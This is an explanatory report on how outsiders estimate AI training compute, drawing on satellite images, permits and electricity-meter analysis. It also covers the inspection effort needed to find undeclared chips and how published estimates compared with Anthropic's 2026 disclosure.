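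Mistaking one type of cooling for another causes much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which remove much more heat per fan, and the model gave 1.5 gigawatts for a single building. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives the building 369 megawatts of IT power, so the first result was more than three times too high. Epoch AI caught the mistake because 1.5 gigawatts was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a similar mistake that made the result 50% too high might have gone unnoticed.

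### What permits and utility filings add

Data centres in the United States normally need air-quality permits because their backup diesel generators pollute. The permit documents give the number of generators and the capacity of each. Companies often install enough to run the whole site at its peak, and then their total capacity provides a second estimate of the site's power that doesn't depend on fans. But some install far fewer, and Epoch AI finds this increasingly common at the largest AI data centres. Gas turbines also need air permits.

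Permit files often include details beyond what the regulator oversees. The air permit application for the first two buildings at Abilene includes blueprints, and other applications name the owner or give the number of planned buildings. A separate Texas filing gave 24 December 2025 as the expected completion date for four data halls and an office. The second building looked unfinished in a September image and finished by 15 January, so Epoch AI used the filing's date as the day the building became fully operational.

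Utilities can provide power figures directly. In 2024 Memphis's public utility published a marked-up satellite image of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older site, showing an existing 8 MW substation and the location of a future 150 MW one. Later images show a third substation about the same size as the second, so the Federation of American Scientists infers that it can also supply about 150 MW. This matches the utility's announcement that it expected to provide another 150 MW. The Federation reports that Epoch AI's estimates for the same site, based on cooling equipment, ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, so the utility's documents were much more precise here than the images.

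A permit records what a company may build, which isn't always what it builds. According to the Federation, SpaceXAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1, but photographs from a chartered aeroplane showed 35 in spring 2025. An estimate of on-site generation based on the permit would have missed more than half of the turbines that spring. The company began removing the extra ones after local residents complained, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

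Plans also go out of date. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that the Wisconsin site would use 3.3 gigawatts by late 2027, when a fourth building was due to open. By May 2026 Microsoft was preparing the ground for a redesigned campus with eleven buildings. Epoch AI now expects the site to have 2.26 gigawatts of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 gigawatts in total at a peak PUE of 1.2. Epoch AI had warned that its Fairwater figures were more speculative than most.

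### A Chinese site with almost no paperwork

Such documents can be scarce outside the United States. Epoch AI lists regulatory filings among its evidence for Abilene, Omaha and Fairwater, but not for Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. The closest document to a permit in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* is a local government notice that one building went through a "completion acceptance filing" in September 2026.

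*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) relies mainly on high-resolution images. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye excluded them as unlikely to house powerful AI chips. Four finished buildings in the other zones have enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

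The images also show signs that the buildings were running. One shows what appears to be water vapour above a cooling tower, and another shows coloured "ghosts" around some of the fans, which indicates that they were turning. On this evidence, three of the four buildings were operating by August 2026. Only 76% of server racks in the area were reportedly occupied, so Epoch AI reduces the three buildings' capacity by about a quarter and estimates that 170 MW was in use.

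No document gave the number or type of chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's estimated sales, allowing four months between sale and installation. They estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, or about a factor of 2 in either direction. At 40% utilisation and the 8-bit rate, the central estimate implies that the chips could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a 90-day run, with a range of 2.2 × 10^26 to 8.7 × 10^26.

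The estimate depends heavily on the type of chip. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, compared with about 1,180 at Colossus 2. An estimator who saw Horinger's buildings without knowing who owned them, and assumed they held Nvidia's latest chips, would have arrived at about 200,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times too many. To check that their own figure was plausible, Cottier and Bye compared it with Huawei's total sales and found that it would account for 11% of the 910C chips. This is a weak test, because Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2025 sales was four times the US Commerce Department's.

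The uncertainty is greater for China as a whole than for the Horinger campus. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of the country's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. The largest tenant files no annual report with US regulators, several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and most primary sources are in Chinese. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi surveyed more than 1,000 facilities, including ones that aren't for AI, and estimate the total at over 24 gigawatts.

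### Sites missing from the database

Epoch AI's database began in November 2025 with 13 American sites that held about 15% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). A year later it had 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and on 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% range of 30–79%. The range is wide partly because nobody knows the world total, which Epoch AI has to infer from its estimates of chip sales.

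The database therefore probably misses more than half of the world's AI compute. Many of the missing sites are likely to be ordinary data centres below 100 MW that nobody wrote about. Still, a method that starts from announcements and news reports is least likely to find a site whose owner wants to keep it secret. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that searching images alone would do much better, because even very large data centres can look too generic to identify unless their location is already known.

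Small sites are even harder to spot. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an analysis of ways to enforce international AI agreements, estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents give off about 10 MW of heat, enough to require cooling towers or a large chiller plant. A site with 1,000 doesn't need cooling towers, so it lacks this visible sign. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit, 1,000 H100s would take almost ten months to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but only 29 days to reach 10^24, the level above which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. Drones and aircraft could see more because they photograph from the side and at centimetre resolution, but they need the consent of the country they fly over or have to fly in secret.

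Amazon's standard data center design has no visible fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover this design, but Epoch expects it to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

### What the chips are doing, and for whom

A satellite image shows a building's capacity better than its use. Construction visibly changes a site from month to month, but the Federation notes that once it is finished, there may be little to see except cars. Vapour and moving fans show that a building is running when the photograph is taken, but not how much of its capacity it is using. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre's average power draw is typically 60–80% of its capacity.

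Thermal images could help somewhat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because chips that run constantly need constant cooling. In March 2026, SatVu launched a thermal satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, which is probably sharp enough to pick out individual buildings. Thermal images would not distinguish training from other work, because chips running models for customers also give off heat. Electricity meters are more promising for making that distinction because they record changes in power continuously.

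Finding out who uses a data center usually takes a document or an announcement. Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1, signed in May 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, moved all of the site's 276,000 H100-equivalents from one developer to another without new construction. Before the deal became public, an estimator would have credited those chips to SpaceXAI. Epoch AI names Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2 but doesn't give their shares. Anthropic's 90-day ceiling there in June 2026 would have been 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP with a third of the site and 4.6 × 10^27 with two-thirds. Epoch AI is less certain who uses some other sites. It lists OpenAI as a "likely" user of Fairwater and Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as "speculative".

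## Can electricity use show that a model is being trained?

A fast meter on a data centre's power supply can probably show that the chips inside are training a model, although the evidence so far comes from simulations. Electricity use is a much rougher guide to how much compute the model took. It can also help a government look for undeclared chips elsewhere on the grid. These three tasks need different data, and even a perfect meter at one site can't detect chips in another building.

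### Converting megawatt-hours into FLOP

Unlike satellite images, which show how much power a site could use, a meter records how much it actually used. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggested estimating FLOP from the energy that reaches a data centre. They compared this to economists using China's electricity consumption to check its reported growth, and warned that coarse energy data might reveal only large violations.

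The conversion is the European Commission's hardware-based formula, with the chip-hours inferred from energy:

C = (E / p) × 3,600 × H × U,

where E is the site's energy use in kilowatt-hours, p the kilowatts it draws for each chip, H the chip's peak speed and U the utilisation. To find p for an H100, Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, starts from Nvidia's eight-chip server, which has a maximum power of 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or 1.28 kW per chip. In practice servers run at about 80% of that, or roughly 1 kW per chip. Cooling adds another 60%, so the site draws 1.6 kW for each chip.

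Suppose a meter records 100,000 megawatt-hours over 90 days, an average of 46 megawatts (MW). At 1.6 kW per chip, that is 62.5 million chip-hours. If the chips ran 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, they performed 8.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below California's threshold. The table shows how this estimate changes when we vary one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value used | Other plausible values | Compute, 10^25 FLOP |
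|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | H100 | GB200, with twice the performance per watt | 8.9–17.8 |
| Number format | 16-bit | 8-bit | 8.9–17.8 |
| Share of energy that went to the run | 100% | 50–100% | 4.5–8.9 |
| Cooling and similar overhead | 60% | 11–110% | 6.8–12.8 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 30–50% | 6.7–11.1 |

Using the lowest value in every row gives 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP and using the highest gives 6.4 × 10^26, a 25-fold range. Knowing the chip type and number format would narrow the range to about sixfold.

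*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) is the source for the GB200's performance and the lowest overhead. It reports measurements from a working site, which are rare. Meta fitted 83,000 GB200 chips into a 150 MW data centre, or 1.8 kW per chip. An outsider using Epoch AI's allowance of about 2.1 kW of IT power per chip would have predicted 72,000, if the 150 MW is all IT power. Part of the difference may come from how Meta runs the chips, which an outsider can't see. Its engineers calculated that the cluster would do the most work with each chip limited to 80% of its maximum power, because the site could then hold more chips. Meta also found that the power meters built into its racks consistently read too high, and it corrected the readings with sensors on the electrical panels.

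An honest developer could supply most of the missing inputs, but energy readings are much weaker evidence against a developer that lies about those inputs. Kimpson, Baker and Graham showed this with measurements on Nvidia's A100 in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). The energy used per operation varied about twofold within 16-bit arithmetic and about 25-fold across number formats. The researchers then calculated how much undeclared computing could take place while the declared work still plausibly explained the total energy. Even when an inspector had confirmed the declared work's number format, the undeclared computing could reach between 0.41 and 1.16 times what the chip could have done at that format's peak speed.

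If that result held for a whole data centre with a peak capacity of 10^26 FLOP over some period, at least 4 × 10^25 FLOP could go undetected in its energy use, four times the European threshold. Adding all the other checks that Kimpson and colleagues considered lowered the upper limit to 0.059. But those checks include observing the chips' operating speed from outside, which no inspector can do yet, and some restrict what the undeclared work could be. The measurements also come from single chips, and nobody has extended them to a facility with thousands of chips.

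### Why training makes power rise and fall

The timing of the power draw is more informative than the total. In pre-training, thousands of chips each process their share of a batch of text, then stop to exchange results, because all of them need the same updated parameters before the next step. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for data-centre power supplies, describes the chips as working in near lockstep. An H100's power draw falls by about 80% within milliseconds when it pauses to communicate, then rises again when it resumes computing.

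Because the chips pause together, the whole site's power demand falls and rises with them. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts an H100's power at 700 watts when busy and about 100 when idle. Including losses in the power supply, the swing is 667 watts per chip, or 67 MW for a job on 100,000 chips. Measured swings repeat at intervals of one second to tens of seconds, depending on the job.

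Serving customers also makes power use fluctuate, sometimes a lot, but not at regular intervals. Requests arrive at irregular times and differ in length, and the software adds new ones to the batch as others finish.

### Recognising the rhythm at the meter

A search for a power cycle at one fixed frequency can miss training because the length of each training step varies. A step ends only when the slowest chip finishes, so an overheating chip or a congested network link can change the cycle's frequency for seconds or hours. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, therefore adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency drifts.

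Their software divides five minutes of meter readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates how strongly the power varies at each frequency in each frame. It then searches for a path through the frames that stays on strong frequencies without jumping around. The score of a path is

V = (S − J) / 36,

where S adds up the strength of the signal along the path, on a logarithmic scale relative to the typical strength in each frame, and J adds up the changes in frequency from one frame to the next, in steps of one-sixteenth of a hertz. The software reports training if the best path scores above a threshold that only 1% of simulated traces without the main training run exceed. In one example without that run, the best path scored 0.73 against a threshold of about 0.91.

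At that false-alarm rate, the method detected at least 96% of unconcealed runs in simulated data, and all of them when the rhythm drifted only moderately. A fixed-frequency test detected 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, because a cycle that repeats about once a second is too fast to show up reliably. Some meters filter out fast changes before recording, so they would need about 3.4 readings a second. Ordinary smart meters record every 15 minutes or every hour, which is far too slow to detect the cycle.

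Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, a site with nothing to detect would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute windows. Kimpson and colleagues instead combined the evidence over a whole day, which produced only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without the main training run. When they tested attempts to disguise training, this method still detected at least 87% of disguised runs over a day. In training tests on a model with only 30 million parameters, the most effective disguises raised the compute needed to reach the same result by 93–267%. The increase may be different for a frontier model.

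All these detection rates depend on how realistic the simulation is. Its model of training uses published measurements and assumes that power falls by about 30% during each pause, which is cautious compared with the 80% that *EasyRider* reports for a single H100. The model of serving customers is the researchers' own, and they haven't checked it against real traces. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes the lack of real-world data on these fluctuations. Grid operators want data centres to smooth out such swings, so the rhythm may be weaker at a real site's meter than in the simulation.

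A more basic limitation is that the meter detects a regular cycle, whatever its cause. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five other loads with a similar cycle, including a non-AI program and a model answering requests that arrived in regular waves. Their detection rules misclassified each load as training at least 97% of the time. An inspector could list each site's known cycles, as gravitational-wave observatories do for their own equipment, but would need access to the site to do so. Without such a list, an alarm would justify further questions but wouldn't prove a violation.

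Reinforcement learning may be harder to recognise than pre-training, because writing attempts at tasks resembles serving customers. The simulations didn't cover it.

A correct alarm doesn't show how much compute the training used. A site may be allowed to do some training, and the rhythm doesn't show which model the chips are training or how large it is. The rhythm does narrow one input to the energy calculation. If the meter shows the cycle on 60 of the 90 days in the earlier example, and energy use was steady, at most two-thirds of the energy went to synchronous training. The estimate then falls from 8.9 × 10^25 to 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

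### Finding undeclared chips on the grid

A developer that declares one data centre could have chips elsewhere. Parshall examined whether grid data could reveal a site with as few as 16 H100s, roughly the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered. At 1.6 kW per chip, the site would draw about 26 kW around the clock, as much as some 20 average American households at about 1.2 kW each. It would probably also need extra air conditioning all year. In a residential area, it would be conspicuous.

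Among businesses, the steadiness of the load is a better clue than its size. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW. Most of them are busy by day and quiet at night, so their average load is about half their peak. A training site's average would be close to its peak in every month. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only 6 had an average above 90% of their peak in a typical month.

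If that proportion held nationally, around 3,700 buildings of that size would be falsely flagged. A simulated sample of American buildings suggests fewer than ten. The measured buildings are mostly universities and public buildings, while the simulated ones follow standardised schedules that make their loads too uneven. The true number could therefore be anywhere in between, but inspectors could handle even the higher one.

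Utilities could also look further up the grid, at the roughly 200,000 feeder lines that carry power from American substations to local customers. A 16-chip site would add about 1% to the peak load on one of a feeder's three wires. During the day, ordinary equipment switching on and off causes larger changes. A sudden 26 kW increase can stand out at night, or when an analyst subtracts the readings from all the customer meters downstream.

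False alarms are the obstacle to recognising training nationally by the rhythm of its electricity use. One false alarm a day on each feeder would add up to 6 million a month, and Parshall calculates that a usable system would need a rate about ten million times lower. Screening customers by the size and steadiness of their load is much more practical.

### Hidden loads that utilities have found

Utilities already search for customers with unusual consumption, mostly cannabis growers and cryptocurrency miners. Court filings in a lawsuit against Sacramento's municipal utility show that it gave police lists of customers whose average draw exceeded about 3.8 kW, a seventh of what a 16-chip site would draw. The utility in Chelan County, Washington, had identified 28 unauthorised cryptocurrency mines by March 2018, partly by watching for sustained jumps in use. Malaysia's national utility used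 smart meters to detect 5,133 cases of electricity theft between 2021 and 2025.

The closest parallel is British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that at the peak there were about 4,000 sites, each drawing 20–40 kW. The utility, BC Hydro, eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. It used about 9,000 measurement points to compare the power entering parts of the grid with customers' meter readings. But it introduced most of this system in 2015, after theft had already begun to fall, so much of the reduction was due to smart meters and simpler analysis.

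These cases show that finding a 26 kW load is technically realistic. They are weaker evidence that anyone would find a training site, because nearly all the customers were stealing electricity or running a business on a household tariff. A utility would have no reason to investigate a site that paid its bills on a commercial tariff unless a regulator asked it to.

Bitcoin mining in China is also a discouraging example. China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, and a government notice that September ordered officials to look for abnormal electricity use. Researchers at Cambridge nevertheless estimated that China had 22.3% of Bitcoin's computing power that month, which they took as a sign of significant underground mining. The notice was too recent to have had much effect, but many miners had evidently survived the closures earlier in the year.

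### How many inspections it would take

Meter data can't clear every building, so inspectors would have to visit some of the rest. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 premises in the United States would remain possible locations for a 16-chip site. If a training run uses n such sites and inspectors choose premises at random, the number of visits that gives a 95% chance of finding at least one is

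k = 235,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/n)).

Spreading the visits over two years gives the numbers below. Those in the last column are higher because inspectors who don't know the size of the sites have to cover several possibilities.

| Training run, FLOP | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year, size known | Inspections a year, size unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,100 | 40,000 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,650 | 6,750 |
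| 10^27 | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

The US workplace-safety regulator carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so a similar agency could easily handle the inspections needed for the two larger runs. These estimates are for inspectors who always recognise a training site when they visit one. If they recognised it only half the time, they would need twice as many visits when the site size is known.

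Larger runs are easier to detect because they need more sites, and inspectors only have to find one. Strict treaties are harder to enforce because they also cover smaller runs, which need fewer sites. Two 16-chip sites could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty within two years, and by the same formula, finding one of them would take about 91,000 inspections a year.

At the other extreme, a developer might put all the chips in one place. A run of 10^27 FLOP within two years needs about 20,000 H100s and 32 MW, as much power as 26,000 homes use. A site drawing that much power is easy to spot in satellite images. The chip count assumes 8-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation and no interruptions, and it would double with 16-bit arithmetic.

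Parshall chose two years because a later run with better chips and methods would probably overtake a slower one. The two-year limit assumes a treaty has already slowed progress. At today's pace the limit is about four and a half months, and finishing in that time would take around 108,000 chips and 170 MW.

### What access each method needs

Public data rarely include a single customer's electricity use, so the energy calculation usually needs the utility's billing records or a meter at the site. Utility records don't depend on the developer's honesty, but they leave out any power that a site generates itself, as Colossus 2 does. Converting the energy into FLOP also requires knowing the chip type, number format and utilisation, and the developer is often the only source for the last two.

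To recognise training, an inspector needs a fast meter that they own and protect against tampering. The site's operator must allow the installation or be legally compelled to. Once the meter is installed, its readings are independent of the developer, unlike those from sensors built into the developer's chips. The inspector still needs some cooperation to set the alarm threshold, which depends on how the site draws power when nobody is training a model there.

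Investigators can search grid data without the developer's cooperation, and possibly without its knowledge. Parshall's screening method can use the hourly readings that about 85% of American commercial meters already collect. But the utility must hand over those readings, and inspectors need a right to enter the buildings they select. Parshall notes that US law protects businesses less strongly than households against such searches. A foreign government would have neither the readings nor the right of entry unless a treaty provided them. Wasil and colleagues suggest that it might have to obtain grid data through espionage.

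### Training spread over many sites

Developers usually train a model in one place because the chips exchange results at every step. Newer methods divide the work among several groups of chips, each with its own copy of the model. Each group trains for many steps before combining its changes with the others', so the connections between sites can be much slower. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research in which such training needed only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. It warns that large training runs could become hard to detect physically within a decade, although it is unclear whether these methods can keep up with frontier training.

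Splitting a training run across data centres makes its energy use harder to interpret, even though the total doesn't fall. If a run of 10^26 FLOP is divided equally among ten data centres, each one's meter records only the energy used for 10^25 FLOP. An estimator has to find all ten and know that they are working on the same model before adding up the figures.

The rhythm in power use should persist at each site, because the chips within a group still work in step. But inspectors would need a fast meter at every site, and finding the same rhythm at several sites wouldn't prove that they belonged to one run. The groups might all pause when they exchange results, which could link them, but nobody has published power measurements from a run split across sites.

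Splitting the training across more sites weakens the signal from each one but gives a search of the grid more chances to find a site. Small sites also limit the size of the model, because each has to hold a complete copy in its chips' memory. Under the memory limit in MIRI's draft treaty, the developer would have to use a smaller model and train it for longer. Parshall calculates that a 10^27 FLOP run would then need about 33,800 sites of 16 chips instead of 1,313. Each site would also need a technician's visit about once a year, so more people would know about the project as the number of sites grew. If the sites were in several countries, no single regulator would have all the electricity records, and the search would depend on every government involved.

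## How close have outside estimates come when developers disclosed figures?

Outside estimates can rarely be checked, because developers of leading models almost never publish their training compute. The best recent test came in December 2026, when Anthropic announced that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. One detailed outside estimate for a group of Claude models had been 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so it was probably at least three times too high. Estimates of chip numbers have been more accurate. Where chipmakers later gave their own totals, the estimates were off by factors of 1.1 to 1.8.

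### What Epoch AI's grades mean

Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they might be. It considers a "confident" estimate 90% likely to be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. It assigns the grade based on which inputs it had to assume and how wrong each assumption could be.

A figure that the developer reported directly counts as "confident", and so does one calculated entirely from reported inputs. Guessing the utilisation doesn't lower the grade. For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, OpenAI disclosed roughly 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia's V100. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, at which a V100 peaks at 125 trillion operations per second, and 30% utilisation:

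C = 2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

At 50% utilisation, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22, still well within a factor of 3. An estimate can drop to "likely" when another input is missing, such as MedBERT's number format. It becomes "speculative" when nearly everything, including the hardware and training time, has to be guessed from plausible ranges.

Each model gets one grade, set by the least certain of its compute, parameter count and dataset size. A model with a fairly good compute figure can therefore get a "speculative" grade if its dataset size was a guess.

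GPT-4 has this lowest grade, yet Epoch AI's 90% range for its compute extends only a factor of 2.3 either side of the middle. The range is presumably narrow because it is based on the assumption that secondhand reports about OpenAI's hardware are roughly right, while the grade reflects the possibility that they are wrong. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the future growth of training compute, also gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, based on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. If both figures come from the same reports, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate.

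All of this describes how much Epoch AI had to assume, but we can only tell how accurate its estimates were by comparing them with figures that developers disclosed.

### Half the models have no estimate

Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* charts Epoch AI's figures, separating those that developers reported from those that Epoch AI estimated. Epoch AI calls a model notable if, for example, it advanced the state of the art, attracted many citations or had over a million monthly users. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) point out in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that most of the dots on the chart are indirect estimates, which can be off by a factor of 30 or more. That is the error allowed for estimates graded "speculative", so it doesn't apply to every dot.

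The larger problem is that half of the models are missing from the chart because researchers couldn't produce any estimate for them, and most of those are frontier models (Ritchie, 2026, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*). On a separate timeline of leading models, none has a figure from its developer, and almost none from the past year has even a crude estimate.

No model on that timeline has an exact published figure to check an estimate against. Estimates also exist only for models whose developers left enough clues, so an estimator who does well on those may do much worse on the rest. Ritchie notes that companies already know their own numbers, since they have to report them to regulators. So a few officials may be able to check some outside estimates today, but the public can't.

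### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made the company's statement in a post on X on 4 December 2026. He wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. He said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took considerably less. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argued in an article on pre-training loss published the same day that algorithms had improved so quickly that total training compute is now a much weaker indicator of a model's ability than its loss. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it put no limit on the pace of its own research.

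The stated figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, according to a clarification on X that backslashN (2026) links to in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. If the figure covered only pre-training, it would not limit the compute used for reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's statement covers only "most" models, so some may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong writer who has published many compute estimates, replied to backslashN that the statement was consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeding that figure. He thought Opus 5.5 probably had too, and that the Opus models below it were probably 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0. Nesov's earlier post, *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, puts the pre-training of a 2026 frontier model at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic's statement doesn't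 refute that estimate, because the largest Claude models may be among the exceptions.

Anthropic's statement also doesn't fully specify how compute is counted. 机器之心 describes the limit as applying to a single training run. If a new Claude model starts from an older one's parameters, as Nesov thinks several did, Anthropic's count may or may not include the older model's compute, and the total under the European Commission's rules could be higher than Anthropic's. Number formats are another difficulty. A reader commenting on Ritchie's article predicted that companies would report FLOP in different ways, so the figures wouldn't be comparable.

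### Scoring an estimate against it

Nesov had estimated that Anthropic initially trained Opus 4.x with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, about as much as 50,000 H100s could do in three months. In his reply, he explains how he changed the estimate after Anthropic's statement. The token counts and compute figures in the table below follow from his other numbers and the 6 × N × D rule.

| Assumption about Opus 4.x | Before the disclosure | After it |
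|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Utilisation when serving customers | 60–70% | about 40% |
| H100s needed | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Pre-training compute, FLOP | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

The serving utilisation is in the table because Nesov had used Anthropic's prices to estimate the model's size. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so at the same price Anthropic's profit margin would look too high unless its chips also ran less efficiently. Halving the model's size would have required a serving utilisation of about 30%, less than half what he had assumed. He cut the size by less instead, and halved the ratio of tokens to parameters to make up the difference.

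Anthropic's statement can't show whether he changed the right assumptions, because it limits only total training compute, and many combinations of model size and training data fit within that limit. For instance, he could have kept the model at 650 billion active parameters and cut the training data to under 26 trillion tokens. That estimate and his would imply quite different costs for training and running Anthropic's next model.

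If the statement covers Opus 4.x, Nesov's original estimate of 3 × 10^26 was too high by a factor of at least 3. The real error is probably larger, because the estimate was for pre-training alone and Anthropic's limit is for all training. The next table shows how the minimum error grows with the amount of post-training.

| Post-training compute as a share of pre-training | Most that pre-training could have taken, FLOP | Original estimate too high by at least |
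|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1 × 10^25 | 3.3 times |
| 67%, as in Epoch AI's GPT-5 estimate | 6.0 × 10^25 | 5 times |
| 200% | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9 times |

These factors are minimums because the models may have been well below the limit. If one of them took only 5 × 10^25 FLOP in total, every factor in the last column doubles. The error could be smaller if Anthropic trained in 8-bit but reported 16-bit equivalents. The actual number of operations could then be almost 2 × 10^26, and the estimate might be only 1.5 times too high. Nesov says it isn't clear what kind of FLOP Anthropic meant.

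His revised figure may still be too high. At 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, it leaves at most 2.7 × 10^25 for everything else, or 37% of the pre-training compute. That would be a modest amount of reinforcement learning for a 2026 model. He seems to have lowered the estimate only about as far as the limit required, and it would need a further cut if the model took "considerably less".

Measured in chip time, the correction was only twofold, because Nesov also switched the model from 8-bit to the slower 16-bit arithmetic.

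Nesov didn't give a range for the estimate, but the miss can be judged against Epoch AI's confidence grades. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true value would fall below 10^26 one time in twenty for a "confident" estimate of 3 × 10^26, about one time in five for a "likely" one, and about three times in ten for a "speculative" one. By the standard Epoch AI applies to GPT-4, the miss was unremarkable. It still affects whether the model counts as a frontier model under California law, because 3 × 10^26 is above the state's threshold and Anthropic's figure is below it.

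Nesov also revised his estimates for models that Anthropic hadn't mentioned. He had expected the first version of a 2027 frontier model to take 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit, and he now expects about 1.5 × 10^27 in 16-bit, again four times less. The estimates had the same error because they relied on the same assumptions, so averaging them would have done little to reduce it.

Not all outside estimates were too high, or at least not by this much. Epoch AI had already put GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, below 10^26 FLOP, at 5 × 10^25. By contrast, the figure of about 10^27 that EconoTimes published for leading models the same month would be more than ten times too high for most of the 2026 Claude models. Still, McCandlish is probably right that outsiders generally guessed too high. Many extrapolated from the growth of chips and spending, or from rising performance, and both methods overestimate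 compute when a developer gets more out of each operation.

### The rest of the record

The other outside estimates that can be checked against a company's figure are mostly about chips. The table below lists three of them, all by Epoch AI, alongside the Claude case.

| Quantity | Outside estimate | Company's figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips of the H100's generation | 4.3 million | 4 million | 1.1 times too high |
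| Nvidia Blackwell chips | 2.54 million | 3 million | 1.2 times too low |
| Amazon Trainium2 chips | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 1.8 times too high |
| Pre-training compute of Opus 4.x | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Probably below 10^26 | At least 3 times too high |

Only the last row is about a model's compute, and the company disclosed only a limit for it. The chip estimates are much more accurate, but that is little evidence of how accurate estimates of training runs are, because those also depend on how a developer divides its chips.

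Tests on open models, such as Li's test of estimating a model's size from its knowledge, partly make up for the shortage of disclosed figures. But the researchers know the answers while they design the method, and open models may differ from the closed ones they want to study. Publishing an estimate before the developer discloses a figure is a harder test.

It would take quite a few comparisons with disclosed figures to show that an estimator's ranges are as reliable as claimed. An estimator whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time would still have a 6% chance of getting eight out of eight right (0.7^8 ≈ 0.058). Ruling out that much overconfidence at the usual 5% level therefore takes nine successes in a row. For leading closed models there is one partial test, and the estimate it checked had no stated range.

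Where developers have disclosed nothing, the gap between two outside estimates still sets a minimum for the error in at least one of them. LifeArchitect.ai's and Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of 62, so at least one must be off by at least the square root of 62, or nearly a factor of 8. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the model may have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit, assuming OpenAI used about 100,000 H100s. That is 4.7 times Epoch AI's figure, so at least one of those two is off by at least a factor of 2.2.

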